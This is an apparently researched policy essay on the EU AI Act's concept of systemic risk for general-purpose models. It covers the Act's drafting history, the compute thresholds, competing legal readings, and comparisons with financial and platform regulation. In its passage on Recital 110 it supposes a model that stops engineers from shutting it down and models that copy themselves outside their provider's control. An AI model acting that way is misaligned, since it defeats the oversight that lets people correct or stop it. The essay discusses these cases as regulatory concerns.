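The duties in Articles 9 to 15 do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and a year later for AI in regulated products. The Digital Omnibus, which came into force on 27 July 2026, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Lawmakers said that the technical standards were late and that national governments had been slow to set up their authorities. According to Pinsent Masons, the Commission had wanted the duties to start earlier if the standards were ready, and by the new dates at the latest. The final dates are fixed, which makes planning easier but means that the duties will not start sooner even if the standards are ready.

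Systems already on the market when the duties start are exempt unless their design changes significantly. The Omnibus clarifies that the exemption covers a whole type and model. If the triage vendor sells its first copy in November 2027 and its program falls under the Annex III date, it can keep selling identical copies to other hospitals for years without meeting the new requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, but a private hospital could keep using its copy after that. The exemption gives vendors a reason to leave old designs unchanged.

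The Omnibus also made the requirements less uniform. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must identify cases where product laws already give equal or better protection and can replace parts of Articles 9 to 15. AI in machinery moves almost entirely to machinery law, and the Commission must add corresponding safety requirements to that law. Lawmakers also softened a duty that supports human oversight. Employers must now take measures to help their staff understand AI, but they don't have to guarantee a particular level of knowledge.

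The Omnibus adds two bans on AI systems, one for those that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent and one for those that make child sexual abuse material. Each ban applies if making such material is the system's purpose or if the provider has failed to take adequate precautions against it. The bans take effect on 2 December 2026, much earlier than the high-risk duties that grew out of the 2019 list. Those duties will start to apply more than two years after the rules for general-purpose models.

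## How did systemic risk enter the AI Act?

The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by their intended purpose, which a general-purpose model doesn't have. Lawmakers spent two years trying to fit such models into the Act, and added the concept of "systemic risk" late in that process. The term seems to have first appeared in the official documents on these models in October 2023, about seven weeks before the political deal.

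### The Council's three attempts

In its proposal, the Commission expected suppliers of pre-trained models only to cooperate with the companies that used those models to build high-risk systems. In *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, an early legal analysis of the deal, Kutterer explains that the Commission mostly had narrow models in mind, such as those that classify images. Cooperation might work for those, since if the hospital's triage vendor buys a model that only reads X-rays, it can ask the supplier for the information it needs and go elsewhere if the supplier won't answer. The vendor has much less leverage over the maker of a model that thousands of firms depend on.

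The national governments tried to fill the gap first. In November 2021 Slovenia, which then held the Council's rotating presidency, proposed an Article 52a on general-purpose AI (GPAI) systems, including those for speech recognition and translation. These systems "should not be considered as having an intended purpose", according to the text in Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021). The Act would not cover them until someone put them to a high-risk use.

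France reversed this in May 2022. It deleted Article 52a and applied some of the high-risk duties to general-purpose systems "which may be used as high risk AI systems", according to Open Future's *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope* (2022). The Czech presidency then proposed that the Commission should decide, after a detailed impact assessment, how the high-risk rules would apply to such systems. *A new approach to regulating AI* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2022) describes this as the settled position of the Council, which adopted it on 6 December 2022.

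According to Kutterer, leaving the details for later avoided a clash between governments that increasingly disagreed. It also left a large loophole, because providers could avoid the duties by excluding high-risk uses in their terms. The Council still focused on intended purpose and considered general-purpose systems only as possible components of high-risk systems. The rules therefore didn't cover dangers outside the listed uses, such as help with making a biological weapon.

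### Rules for every foundation model

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, six days before the Council adopted its position. By January, ChatGPT had more than 100 million users. The European Parliament was working more slowly than the Council, so it had time to react, and in June 2023 it adopted a position with a new Article 28b on foundation models.

Parliament wanted the provider of any foundation model to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. Providers would have to involve independent experts and document the risks they could not remove. Providers of models that generate text or images would also have to publish summaries of the copyrighted material used in training and design the models not to produce illegal content.

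The HLEG's 2019 requirement on societal well-being covered democracy and the environment, but the Commission left that requirement out of its duties for high-risk AI systems. Parliament restored both without creating a category of systemic risk. It listed what providers should protect and made all providers responsible for protecting it. The list did not include loss of control, which would have had to be covered under safety.

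The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio was among those who thought binding rules were essential. Stanford CRFM (2023), a research centre on foundation models, quotes him in its map of the positions as saying that exempting foundation models "goes completely against the European values of protecting the public". The centre itself called it myopic to place every burden on the companies that build applications, since model providers often have the bargaining power to shape the contracts.

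The main difficulty with Article 28b was that it would have given a small start-up the same duties as OpenAI. The think tank Bruegel argued in *Adapting the European Union AI Act to deal with generative artificial intelligence* that this was unnecessary and could strengthen the firms already far ahead.

### Spain's second tier

Spain held the Council presidency in the second half of 2023 and led the final talks with Parliament and the Commission. On 17 October it sent the other governments a note, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). The note appears to be the first official document to link "systemic risk" with foundation models.

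Spain suggested documentation and testing duties for all foundation models and stricter duties for "very capable" ones. Providers of very capable models would submit them to red teaming by outside experts, set up a system for assessing and reducing risks, and undergo independent checks. Spain argued that nobody fully understood what such models could do, and it wanted them monitored for possible systemic risks, such as danger to life or public health at large and harm to democracy through massive disinformation.

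Because no one could yet measure these capabilities reliably, Spain proposed using training compute as a proxy, but gave no figure for the threshold. It would match the training compute of the best models expected in 2024 or 2025. The provider of a model above the threshold could argue that the model was not very capable, and a new AI Office could add models below the threshold in exceptional cases.

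Spain also wanted extra duties for general-purpose systems with at least 10,000 business users or 45 million end users. In *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* (2023), Google urged lawmakers to reject this category and warned that the proposed thresholds might be poor measures of risk. The negotiators later dropped the category as a separate tier.

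Parliament and the Council seemed close to agreement on a tiered approach after their meeting of 24 October. *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?* (Kohn and van Neerven, 2023) reports that Parliament gave up its plan to apply the same rules to all foundation models. But the two institutions still disagreed about who should define the top tier. The Council wanted the Commission to do it within 18 months of the Act's entry into force, while Parliament thought the decision was important enough to be made in the Act itself.

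In Spain's draft of early November, the top tier covered "high-impact" models that could "disseminate systemic risks along the value chain", whether or not anyone built them into a high-risk system. This gave lawmakers a reason to regulate a model before it had a purpose, which dealt with the problem left over from 2021.

The advocacy group AlgorithmWatch objected to this definition in *Generative AI must be neither the stowaway nor the gravedigger* (2023). It argued that the amount of data or compute describes a model and not its effect on society. More training could make a model safer, it said, and someone with bad intentions could do a lot of harm with an average one. AlgorithmWatch also thought that a focus on future risk would distract from existing problems, such as the unchecked use of personal data and the exploitation of data workers. It preferred to divide responsibility between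 developers and deployers according to what each controls.

Stanford CRFM supported two tiers but wanted to base the upper one on demonstrated impact, for example the number of customers, users or applications that depend on a model. That would address part of AlgorithmWatch's complaint. But a newly trained model has no users, so such a test would cover it only after it had spread.

### The case for self-regulation

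The talks broke down on 9 November, when several governments at a technical meeting objected to any rules for foundation models. Parliament's representatives reportedly left two hours early. Dragoș Tudorache, one of Parliament's lead negotiators, called foundation models the "most difficult" issue in the talks and said there were "strong forces at play", according to IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*.

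France, Germany and Italy's *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023) proposed an alternative for foundation models, "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". The three governments thought the Act should regulate uses of AI rather than the technology, because "the inherent risks lie in the application". They were willing to accept rules for general-purpose systems, but for foundation models they opposed "un-tested norms" and a two-tier approach.

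The mandatory part was a model card, a document describing a model's capabilities and limits. It might include the number of parameters, the intended use, and the results of bias studies and security tests. An AI governance body could check the cards, and companies could report developers who broke the code. There would be no sanctions at first, but if developers repeatedly ignored breaches, lawmakers could introduce them after a study of what had gone wrong.

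Kohn and van Neerven attribute the change of course to pressure from the German company Aleph Alpha and the French start-up Mistral, which feared falling further behind American and Chinese rivals. Among European business groups, DigitalEurope opposed a two-tier regime, but an alliance of small and medium-sized technology firms wanted requirements on foundation models, presumably because its members build products on them and would otherwise have to do the checking themselves.

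The three governments were right that nobody had tried such rules and that the rules departed from the Act's original design. Their claim about where risk lies is less convincing. If a model can explain how to make a nerve agent, every application built on it may carry that danger, and a firm that makes a homework app is badly placed to remove it.

### From 10^26 to 10^25

The Commission circulated a compromise on 19 November. It kept the two tiers, replaced "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model", and proposed to identify systemic risk initially by computing power. It also included codes of practice, which partly met the demands of France, Germany and Italy.

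Spain proposed a version of this to the governments on 28 November in another note, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). The note defined "systemic risk at Union level" in terms of the most advanced models and serious harm to the economy, society, national security or public health. It set one threshold at 10^26 FLOP and a second at 10,000 business users. Spain again gave uncertainty as the reason for the tier, saying that a model's outputs "may not be known and understood" when its provider develops and releases it.

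Eight days later, a leaked draft of 6 December, *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), set the compute figure ten times lower, at 10^25. The number of business users was no longer a threshold in the main test, but it remained one of the factors the Commission could consider when designating a model. The draft also widened the definition of systemic risk to include harm to fundamental rights.

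The negotiators agreed on the rules for models after 22 hours of talks, and on the whole Act on 8 December. Agence Europe reported that the codes stayed, but to help providers comply with binding duties rather than to replace those duties. Fortune (2023) carried a Bloomberg report, based on an EU document, that only OpenAI's GPT-4 would automatically exceed the new threshold.

France still thought the threshold was too low and would cover too many models. According to Open Future's *Compromise text approved by the Member States* (2024), France backed down before the governments unanimously approved the text on 2 February 2024.

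The public record does not show who proposed 10^25. The draft of 6 December marks its changes from an earlier Commission version, which suggests that the Commission was closely involved in the drafting, but not that it proposed the number. Kutterer reports that negotiators discussed figures from 10^21 to 10^26. She credits the idea of regulating by compute to a research centre on AI governance, and notes that a prominent July 2023 paper had used 10^26 as an example threshold.

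A plausible reason for the cut is that a threshold of 10^26 would probably have covered no existing model, while 10^25 covered the best-known one. However, none of the three negotiating texts gives this reason, and in October Spain had been willing to target models that did not exist yet.

### Platforms, banks and Bletchley

The term "systemic risk" comes from finance, where it refers to failures that spread from one institution to the rest. Carey (2025) argues in *Regulating Uncertainty* that the AI Act departs from this meaning, because many of the harms it covers come from a model's effects on society. It is unknown what, if anything, the drafters meant to take from the financial concept. In its notes, Spain explained the new tier by the unknown capabilities of advanced models and made no comparison with banks.

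The link to the Digital Services Act is better documented. That law already required very large online platforms to assess systemic risks, though Carey points out that it doesn't define them. In its October note, Spain cited the law as the model for one feature, a register of approved outside testers similar to the "trusted flaggers" who report illegal content to platforms.

Kutterer sees a broader resemblance in the structure, which sets basic duties for everyone and heavier ones for a few large players. She compares the right to contest a classification to the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on dominant platforms, and suggests that lawmakers included it because they knew so little about the risks specific to advanced models. Spain's figures of 10,000 business users and 45 million end users also match that law's thresholds. These similarities suggest that the drafters were reusing regulatory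 tools they knew, but are weaker evidence that they thought a powerful model and a social network were dangerous in the same way.

Spain's examples in October had not included loss of control, but the draft of 6 December lists "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" and models that copy themselves. The first phrase is also in the Bletchley Declaration, which governments signed at a British summit on AI safety on 1 November 2023. The point about self-copying models, like much of the rest of the list, closely follows a G7 code of conduct published two days before the summit. The worry about loss of control, which the HLEG had cut down to a footnote in 2019, therefore seems to have returned through these two recent international texts. France, Germany and Italy had endorsed both, which probably made the list easier to accept than the tiers.

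## What counts as a systemic risk under the AI Act?

Article 3(65) of the Act sets three conditions for a systemic risk. The risk must be specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU's market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, meaning the companies that build on a model and on one another's products.

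Lawyers can read several of these phrases in more than one way. In April 2026 the University of Cambridge and the Institute for Law & AI launched a legal commentary on the Act's general-purpose AI rules. Its general editor, Christoph Winter, thinks many of the most consequential provisions "admit of more than one reasonable interpretation" (Institute for Law & AI, *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law*, 2026). The contributors therefore set out the strongest arguments on each side and say when they favour one.

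### How the parts fit together

Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. One model's test scores therefore don't show whether its capabilities are high-impact, because that depends on how capable the other models are. The compute presumption at least gives companies a number to compare their models against.

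The market phrase is oddly worded. Read literally, it requires a significant impact on the market, caused by either reach or harm. The harm need not have happened yet, since "reasonably foreseeable" effects are enough.

The phrase about the value chain fits some risks better than others. If a general-purpose model underrates heart attacks in women, a triage product built on it may have the same fault, which may then affect every hospital that buys the product. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, call this "vertical" diffusion, as opposed to the "horizontal" spread of harmful content among a platform's users. But when a criminal asks a company's own chatbot for help with an attack, the harm doesn't pass through a value chain, so regulators have to read the phrase loosely to cover that case.

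It is also unclear whether capability alone is enough to put a model in the systemic-risk class. Article 51 puts a model in that class if it has high-impact capabilities. Hacker and colleagues think the model must also pose a risk that meets the full definition, because otherwise the rules would cover an advanced model with nearly perfect guardrails. The European Commission partly agrees in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). When a provider notifies the Commission of a model, it can argue that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. But the Commission will not accept safeguards as the reason, because it thinks a model with safeguards still poses the risk and the provider must keep assessing it.

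The Commission's argument is stronger. Someone might steal the model or bypass its guardrails, and a company that escaped the rules because of its guardrails would no longer be required by those rules to maintain the guardrails. The most advanced models therefore have few ways to escape the rules. This fits the summary in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), in which the Act regulates systems according to their risks and general-purpose models according to their capabilities. The rest of the definition matters mostly for deciding which risks a provider has to examine.

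### The examples in the preamble

The AI Act's preamble lists examples of systemic risk in *Recital 110*, which the European Commission reproduces. The list starts with broad harms, including major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, and the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content. It then covers dangers that governments had already discussed internationally. Models might make it easier to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. Models with access to tools might control physical equipment and interfere with critical infrastructure. The list also includes bias, disinformation, loss of privacy, and a single event that sets off a chain reaction affecting an entire city.

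Two of the examples concern control. One, "unintended issues of control", was already listed in the December 2023 draft and would cover a model that does something its developers and users did not want, without anyone misusing it. For example, a company might tell a model to keep a service running, and the model might then stop engineers from switching it off for repairs. The other example is a model that copies itself or trains other models. A model that had copied itself to outside computers could keep running after its provider shut down the original. Training other models recalls the HLEG's 2018 worry about an AI that builds its own successor.

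According to the recital, systemic risks "increase with model capabilities and model reach". They also depend on factors such as the model's autonomy, how its provider releases it and whether someone could remove its guardrails. The list is open-ended and, like the rest of the preamble, not binding. Some of the examples are hard to reconcile with the definition, because older and weaker models also produce biased text and false claims. Whether such harms count depends on how one reads the word "specific" in the definition.

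### What does "specific" mean?

Hacker and colleagues find three possible meanings, and the example of a cyberattack shows how much the choice matters. Suppose a criminal wants to break into a hospital's network. An older chatbot could write a convincing email that tricks an employee into giving away a password. A much more advanced model might find an unknown flaw in the network and write a program to exploit it.

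On one reading, the kind of risk has to be specific to the most advanced models. Help with cyberattacks fails this test because the older chatbot also offers some help. Disinformation and bioterrorism would probably fail it too. This reading would exclude many of the dangers lawmakers named in Recital 110, so it is hard to believe they intended it.

Another possibility is that the level of risk has to be specific to the most advanced models. The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, so models can be compared by how much risk they add. Suppose a successful attack would cost the hospital €10 million. If the older chatbot raises the criminal's chance of success by one percentage point, it adds €100,000 of expected damage per attempt, while an advanced model that raises the chance by ten points adds €1 million. On these invented figures, the risk from help with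 cyberattacks is specific to the most advanced models because they add ten times as much expected damage. If both models added €1 million, the risk would not be specific, however large the damage.

Under the broadest reading, the risk only has to come from a capability that the most advanced models have, even if other models have it too. Writing text and computer code are such capabilities. Help with cyberattacks would then count without any comparison between models, and even the older chatbot's trick email would be an example. False statements and discrimination would count for the same reason.

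The Commission's guidelines do not discuss these readings, but they effectively rule out the broadest one. Providers who want to show that a model lacks high-impact capabilities are told to submit evidence such as actual or forecast benchmark results, which would be pointless if the ordinary ability to write text counted as a high-impact capability. The guidelines are less help in choosing between a reading based on the kind of risk and one based on the level of risk. The second fits better with Recital 110, which says that risk grows with capability, and with the Code of Practice, which includes cyber offence among the risks that every signatory of the safety chapter must assess. Hacker and colleagues conclude that this reading prevails, although they would prefer a more open one.

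If a risk must be greater in the most advanced models to count as systemic, false statements may drop out of the category because models have improved, even if such statements still do a great deal of harm. Hacker and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found invented information in 40% of cases for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and 29% for its successor, GPT-4. They see only a narrow argument for keeping false statements in the category, which is that people are more likely to act on them when a fluent model supports them with plausible sources.

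### When a model stops being the "most advanced"

Because "most advanced" is a ranking, a model's position can change when a competitor releases something better. Hacker and colleagues call this a "moving target problem". The older model could lose its systemic-risk status even though banks and hospitals may still rely on it and it may be just as useful to attackers as before. Hacker and colleagues add that if progress slows and many models reach a similar level, nobody will be able to tell where the top group ends.

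The Commission expects the standard to rise as models become more capable. But it judges at the time of notification whether a model is among the most advanced, and its guidelines contain no procedure for automatically removing a model when a better one appears. If the Commission designated the model on its own initiative, the provider can ask for a reassessment after six months, but must give detailed new reasons. So a model already in the category is unlikely to leave it just because it has aged.

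This doesn't solve the problem for newcomers. Suppose one company released a leading model in 2025 and another releases an equally capable one in 2028, when the leaders are far ahead. The newcomer can argue that its model is not among the most advanced, and might avoid duties that the older company still has. One could defend this difference on the grounds that an attacker who can already use the 2025 model gains little from another one like it. That is a reasonable argument about marginal risk, but an attacker could still use the newer model to harm a hospital.

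The Commission could still designate the newcomer if its impact were equivalent to that of the most advanced models. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 111* also presents significant impact on the market due to a model's reach as an alternative to high-impact capabilities. This lets the Commission address a weaker model that millions of people use, but it is hard to reconcile with a definition in which every systemic risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities.

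Hacker and colleagues would rather define systemic risk separately from deciding which models carry the extra duties. They point out that people have used image models well behind the frontier to make fake nude pictures of others, and they think the law should be able to treat such harm as systemic when it is severe and widespread. Lawmakers could still limit the duties to models above a certain capability or companies above a certain size, to spare small firms or concentrate enforcement.

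This would be clearer than the current text, though it would change less than it might seem to. If lawmakers kept the same thresholds, the duties would fall on the same companies, but those companies would also have to examine serious risks that their models share with older ones.

### Does the harm have to be economic?

A model that helped sway an election would damage democracy, but the economic harm might be impossible to show. If "significant impact on the Union market" means an economic effect, the model's provider could argue the damage isn't a systemic risk. Hacker and colleagues suggest that the phrase may come from the Act's legal basis, a treaty article that lets the EU harmonise rules for its internal market, and from the Act's roots in product-safety law.

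They consider the economic reading outdated and prefer a broader one. They argue that the EU's market is created by law and that fundamental rights are among the rules that constitute it, so the impact on the market includes harm to those rights. The wording partly supports this, because the market impact can be "due to" negative effects on rights or society. They acknowledge that this is not conclusive, since the definition still seems to require a market impact in addition to the harm.

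In practice, most very large harms, including those from cyberattacks, have economic effects. On 25 June 2026 the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors the stability of the EU's financial system, issued its *Warning on systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models* (2026). The board's remit is systemic risk in the financial sense, but an attack that threatened banks across the EU would also affect the market. Hacker and colleagues make a similar point about discrimination, which can keep people out of jobs they would do well.

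The phrase is therefore unlikely to exclude a catastrophe, but it could matter for harm to elections or privacy, where a company could dispute any estimate of the economic cost. Lawmakers could have left it out without exceeding the EU's powers, because the Digital Services Act has the same legal basis and its systemic-risk rules for platforms contain no such limit. Hacker and colleagues want new guidance or a recital to clarify that market impact isn't purely economic, and they want the phrase eventually deleted.

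### Did lawmakers write their uncertainty into the law?

Carey agrees that general-purpose models need regulation but objects to the category of systemic risk. He argues that lawmakers used the term as a stand-in for what they did not know, and so made uncertainty a lasting part of the law. He calls the definition of high-impact capabilities recursive, because it refers only to what the best models can already do. The compute threshold is more exact, but a company cannot learn from it which harms to prevent. Borrowing from the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, Carey calls such formulas "empty".

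Carey expects the companies to supply much of the missing content, since they have the expertise and run the tests. He thinks they will favour risks that engineers can measure over harm to fundamental rights. Chair AI Regulation's *Fitting “Systemic Risks” into a Taxonomy in the EU CoP* summarises a related worry from the legal researcher Theodoros Karathanasis. He worries that because the definition contains both "high-impact" and "significant impact", readers can confuse the source of a risk with the extent of its effects. A company might exploit this to argue that a serious risk is not a systemic one.

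Carey also sees a gap between the rules for models and the rules for systems. A company that builds an ordinary chatbot on an advanced model may have only transparency duties, even though the model's risks reach people through such products. He admits that giving these companies more duties could overburden small firms.

The case for an open term starts from the same lack of knowledge, because a closed list would have written the guesses of 2023 into law. Spain had pointed to this lack of knowledge during the negotiations, and lawmakers acknowledged in Recital 111 that people may understand a model's capabilities better once it is on the market.

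One of Carey's examples supports this. The EU regulated the mesh size of fishing nets so that small fish could escape, in line with the science of the time. Experts later questioned this clear rule because catching the largest fish left behind a stock that bred smaller ones. Carey recognises that detailed rules are hard for regulators to adapt to surprises, but easier for companies to plan around than open ones.

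Carey's criticism is weakest for the most extreme dangers. The threshold is meant to pick out models, and lawmakers described the harms elsewhere. Recital 110 makes clear that they were worried about models that could help with a nerve agent or copy themselves. Carey's article also doesn't deal with the Commission's guidelines, which answer some practical questions. Under them, for example, the provider has to prove that a powerful model is harmless. But the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, so a lawyer could not tell a company for certain whether it must treat false statements as a systemic risk.

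An open term also needs updating, and the Act gives this job to the Commission, which can add benchmarks for high-impact capabilities and must adjust the thresholds when technology makes it necessary. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal Commission note made a review of the compute threshold a priority for the year but gave less priority to the criteria for systemic risk. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April the Commission had not committed to changing the threshold, despite requests from experts and governments.

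These delays are better evidence for Carey's argument than the wording of the definition is. Lawmakers had good reason to leave details open in 2023, when they had few advanced models to learn from. That reason gets weaker as the Commission gains experience with such models, yet the Commission still puts off the criteria.

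## Does "systemic" mean a dangerous model or a fragile network of systems?

Economists used the term "systemic risk" long before the EU applied it to AI, and most of them mean something different by it. In finance, the danger comes from the connections and similarities between institutions, so a system can be fragile even if none of its parts is especially dangerous. The AI Act instead starts from what a single model can do. Both problems are real, and a rule that addresses only one can miss the other.

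### Dominoes and common shocks

A widely cited definition of systemic risk, from Kaufman and Scott's *What Is Systemic Risk* (2003), is the probability that an entire system breaks down, as opposed to individual parts of it. The evidence for it is correlation, such as many banks failing at about the same time.

Economists have used the term "systemic risk" in three ways. Some mean a big shock that hits most of the economy at once. Others mean a chain reaction in which bank A can't repay bank B, B loses more than its capital, and so B can't repay bank C. Still others mean a common shock, in which one bank fails and depositors who realise that other banks hold similar loans withdraw their money before anyone has worked out which banks are sound.

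Chain reactions seem to be rarer than the domino metaphor suggests. When the American bank Continental Illinois failed in 1984, nearly 2,300 other banks had money in it. The federal insurer protected them all, but congressional staff calculated that only 27 would have become insolvent even if creditors had lost 60 cents on the dollar, more than ten times the actual loss. Kaufman and Scott concluded that trouble at one American bank spreads almost exclusively to banks with similar risks. They were writing before the 2008 financial crisis, so they may have been too optimistic about chain reactions. Their point about similar risks is more useful for AI, because companies that owe each other nothing can still depend on the same model.

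Schwarcz (2008), in *Systemic Risk*, defines systemic risk as the risk that a shock will set off a chain of failures or large losses, making capital more expensive or harder to get. He compares the problem to herders overgrazing a shared pasture. Each firm keeps the profit from its risks but bears only part of the damage, so it has too little reason to hold back unless the law gives it one. He also warns against using "systemic" as a political label for any large financial failure.

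The EU has had a legal definition of systemic risk since *Regulation (EU) No 1092/2010* (2010), which set up the European Systemic Risk Board. Hacker and colleagues quote it as covering a risk of disruption in the financial system that could seriously harm the internal market and the real economy. According to EUR-Lex's summary, the current wording also covers harm to the economy of a single member state. Neither version requires a chain of failures. Both mention the internal market, so the AI Act's odd requirement of an impact on the EU's market at least has a precedent in financial law.

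Financial regulation defines systemic risk less precisely than Hacker and colleagues suggest when they contrast it with the AI Act. The Act's drafters borrowed a term that economists had not agreed on how to define. Several years after Kaufman and Scott's article, *Defining Systemic Risk Operationally* still found the term too "vague and amorphous" to identify in advance which firms' failures would do the most damage.

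### Ten firms and one model

Suppose ten firms each use an AI tool that fails on 1% of days. If the tools fail independently, the chance that all ten fail on the same day is 0.01^10, or 10^-20, which is about once in 270 million billion years. If the firms all build their tools on one model, and the tools fail only when the model does, the chance is 1%, or three to four days a year.

| On a given day | Ten unrelated tools | Ten tools on one model |
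|---|---|---|
| Chance that a particular firm's tool fails | 1% | 1% |
| Average number of failures | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance that at least one tool fails | about 9.6% | 1% |
| Chance that all ten fail | 10^-20 | 1% |

Each firm faces the same 1% risk in both cases, and sharing a model makes a day with no failures more likely. But when the shared model fails, it fails at every firm at once, so customers can't turn to another firm for help.

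Real tools fall somewhere in between. If half of each tool's failures come from the shared model and half from the firm's own software, the chance that all ten fail together is still about 0.5%, because a fault in the model stops them all.

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), both at the US Federal Reserve, work out a general version of this for AI agents in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*. They distinguish the risk that one bank's agent makes a mistake, which the bank can check, from the risk from many agents running on the same model. Adding more agents doesn't reduce the shared risk. Cutting some of the links between agents makes it harder for a fault to spread, but the agents all still depend on the model. Nagaraj and Lee use only illustrative numbers, so they explain how this risk behaves without estimating how large it is.

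### A fraud detector and a virus expert

The ten-firm example illustrates ecosystem risk, the risk that connected or similar systems will fail together or cause one another to fail. The AI Act mainly addresses model-level hazard, the risk of severe harm from what one model can do or tends to do. Two invented cases show how much these risks can differ.

Suppose every bank in a country uses the same general-purpose model to detect fraud. The model is years behind the best ones and couldn't help anyone build a weapon. One payday, after a faulty update, it flags salaries as stolen money, and all the banks freeze their customers' accounts at once. People can't pay their rent and shops can't pay their suppliers. An economist would readily call this systemic. Under the AI Act, the provider could argue that the model's capabilities are far from high-impact, although the Commission might still try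 to designate the model because of its reach.

A model with only three customers, all drug companies, might be able to guide a beginner through making a dangerous virus. No network of users would depend on it, and hardly anyone would notice if it stopped working, but one employee who misused it could start an epidemic. The AI Act's systemic-risk rules are meant to catch this kind of danger, which a bank supervisor looking for linked institutions would miss.

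One can still call the virus model systemic in a financial sense. An epidemic would be a big shock, and Kaufman and Scott's "big shock" meaning of systemic risk doesn't require contagion between institutions. However, they point out that this meaning leaves open how the damage spreads. It also makes systemic risk common almost by definition, since any sufficiently large disaster qualifies.

A single model can pose both risks. If most banks ran their payments on one of the most advanced models, a fault in that model could stop the payments, and a criminal might use the same model to attack the banks.

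### Where do platforms and institutions come in?

Hacker and colleagues want a broader concept of systemic risk and divide it into four levels. At the single-model level, many organisations depend on one model, so its biases affect hiring, lending and content moderation at the same time. At the multi-model level, different models fail in similar ways, perhaps because their developers used similar data, as when trading programs at several banks all sell at once. The model-platform level covers AI inside large online services, where recommendation systems can spread its output to millions of people. At the model-institution level, a public body builds AI into its decisions. For example, a police force might use a program that learns from biased arrest records and keeps sending patrols to the same neighbourhoods.

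The virus model is hard to place on any of these levels, because even the single-model level is about wide adoption and this model has three customers. It fits better with the criteria that Hacker and colleagues propose separately, which include the scale of the damage and whether anyone can reverse it. Their levels are a good guide to ecosystem risk but have no obvious place for hazards that come from the model itself.

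They think the Digital Services Act identifies systemic risk better than the AI Act does. The Digital Services Act lists four groups of harms that the largest platforms and search engines must assess: illegal content; harm to fundamental rights; harm to public debate, elections and public security; and harm related to public health, children and gender-based violence. A service has these duties if at least 45 million people in the EU use it each month. The duties don't depend on how advanced its technology is, so an old platform keeps them as long as enough people use it.

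A similar test for AI models would cover the fraud detector if enough people depended on it, but not the virus model. The Digital Services Act doesn't use the financial meaning of "systemic" either. Each platform assesses risks from the design and functioning of its own service, so its assessment might not reveal that five platforms had bought the same moderation model. Neither law requires a company to look for failures across a whole industry.

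The two laws overlap when a platform contains a general-purpose model. Under Recital 118 of the AI Act, a large platform that manages its risks under the Digital Services Act is presumed to meet the corresponding AI Act duties, unless significant risks emerge that the platform rules don't cover. Hacker and colleagues think this can work only if companies examine how the model and the platform affect each other. Their example is Grok, a chatbot that produced sexual images of people without their consent on the social network X. The scale of the harm depended on combining a model that could make such images with a platform that could spread them quickly, so assessing either one alone could miss it.

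### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Firms could reduce ecosystem risk by buying from different AI companies, but only if the companies' models fail in different ways. Computer scientists study the problem of shared failures as "algorithmic monoculture", a term taken from the farming practice of planting a single crop. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) recounts that Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021 that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than separate, less consistent judgments. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) gives the example of a credit applicant who fails at one bank and would fail at every other bank too.

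*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models, using two sets of multiple-choice questions and a test in which models rated job applicants. It looked at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, so that two good models wouldn't count as similar just because both were right. On one set of 14,042 questions, the two models chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices. On the other set, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices. Mistakes were more similar between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

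Kim and colleagues then simulated a job market with 20 firms, each interviewing the top quarter of applicants. If the firms ranked people at random, almost everyone would get at least one interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% of applicants got none, though some of them may have been unsuitable. If all the firms used the same model, they would invite the same people and leave out 75%.

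But the effects were mixed in a second simulation, where each firm could hire one person and each applicant could accept one job. When all the firms used one model, applicants who found work got jobs they liked better, because the most popular candidates had several offers to choose from. The firms did worse, since they were less likely to hire the candidates whom human reviewers had rated highest.

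Copies of the same model are even more alike. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten agents running on one model answered 50 forecasting questions. Their errors had an average correlation of about 0.68, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical errors. A group of N forecasters whose errors have an average correlation of ρ is usually counted as equivalent to N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent forecasters, which is about 1.4 for these ten agents. The group was right 67.6% of the time and a single agent 70.2%, a difference within the margin of error, so the other nine agents did not measurably improve accuracy.

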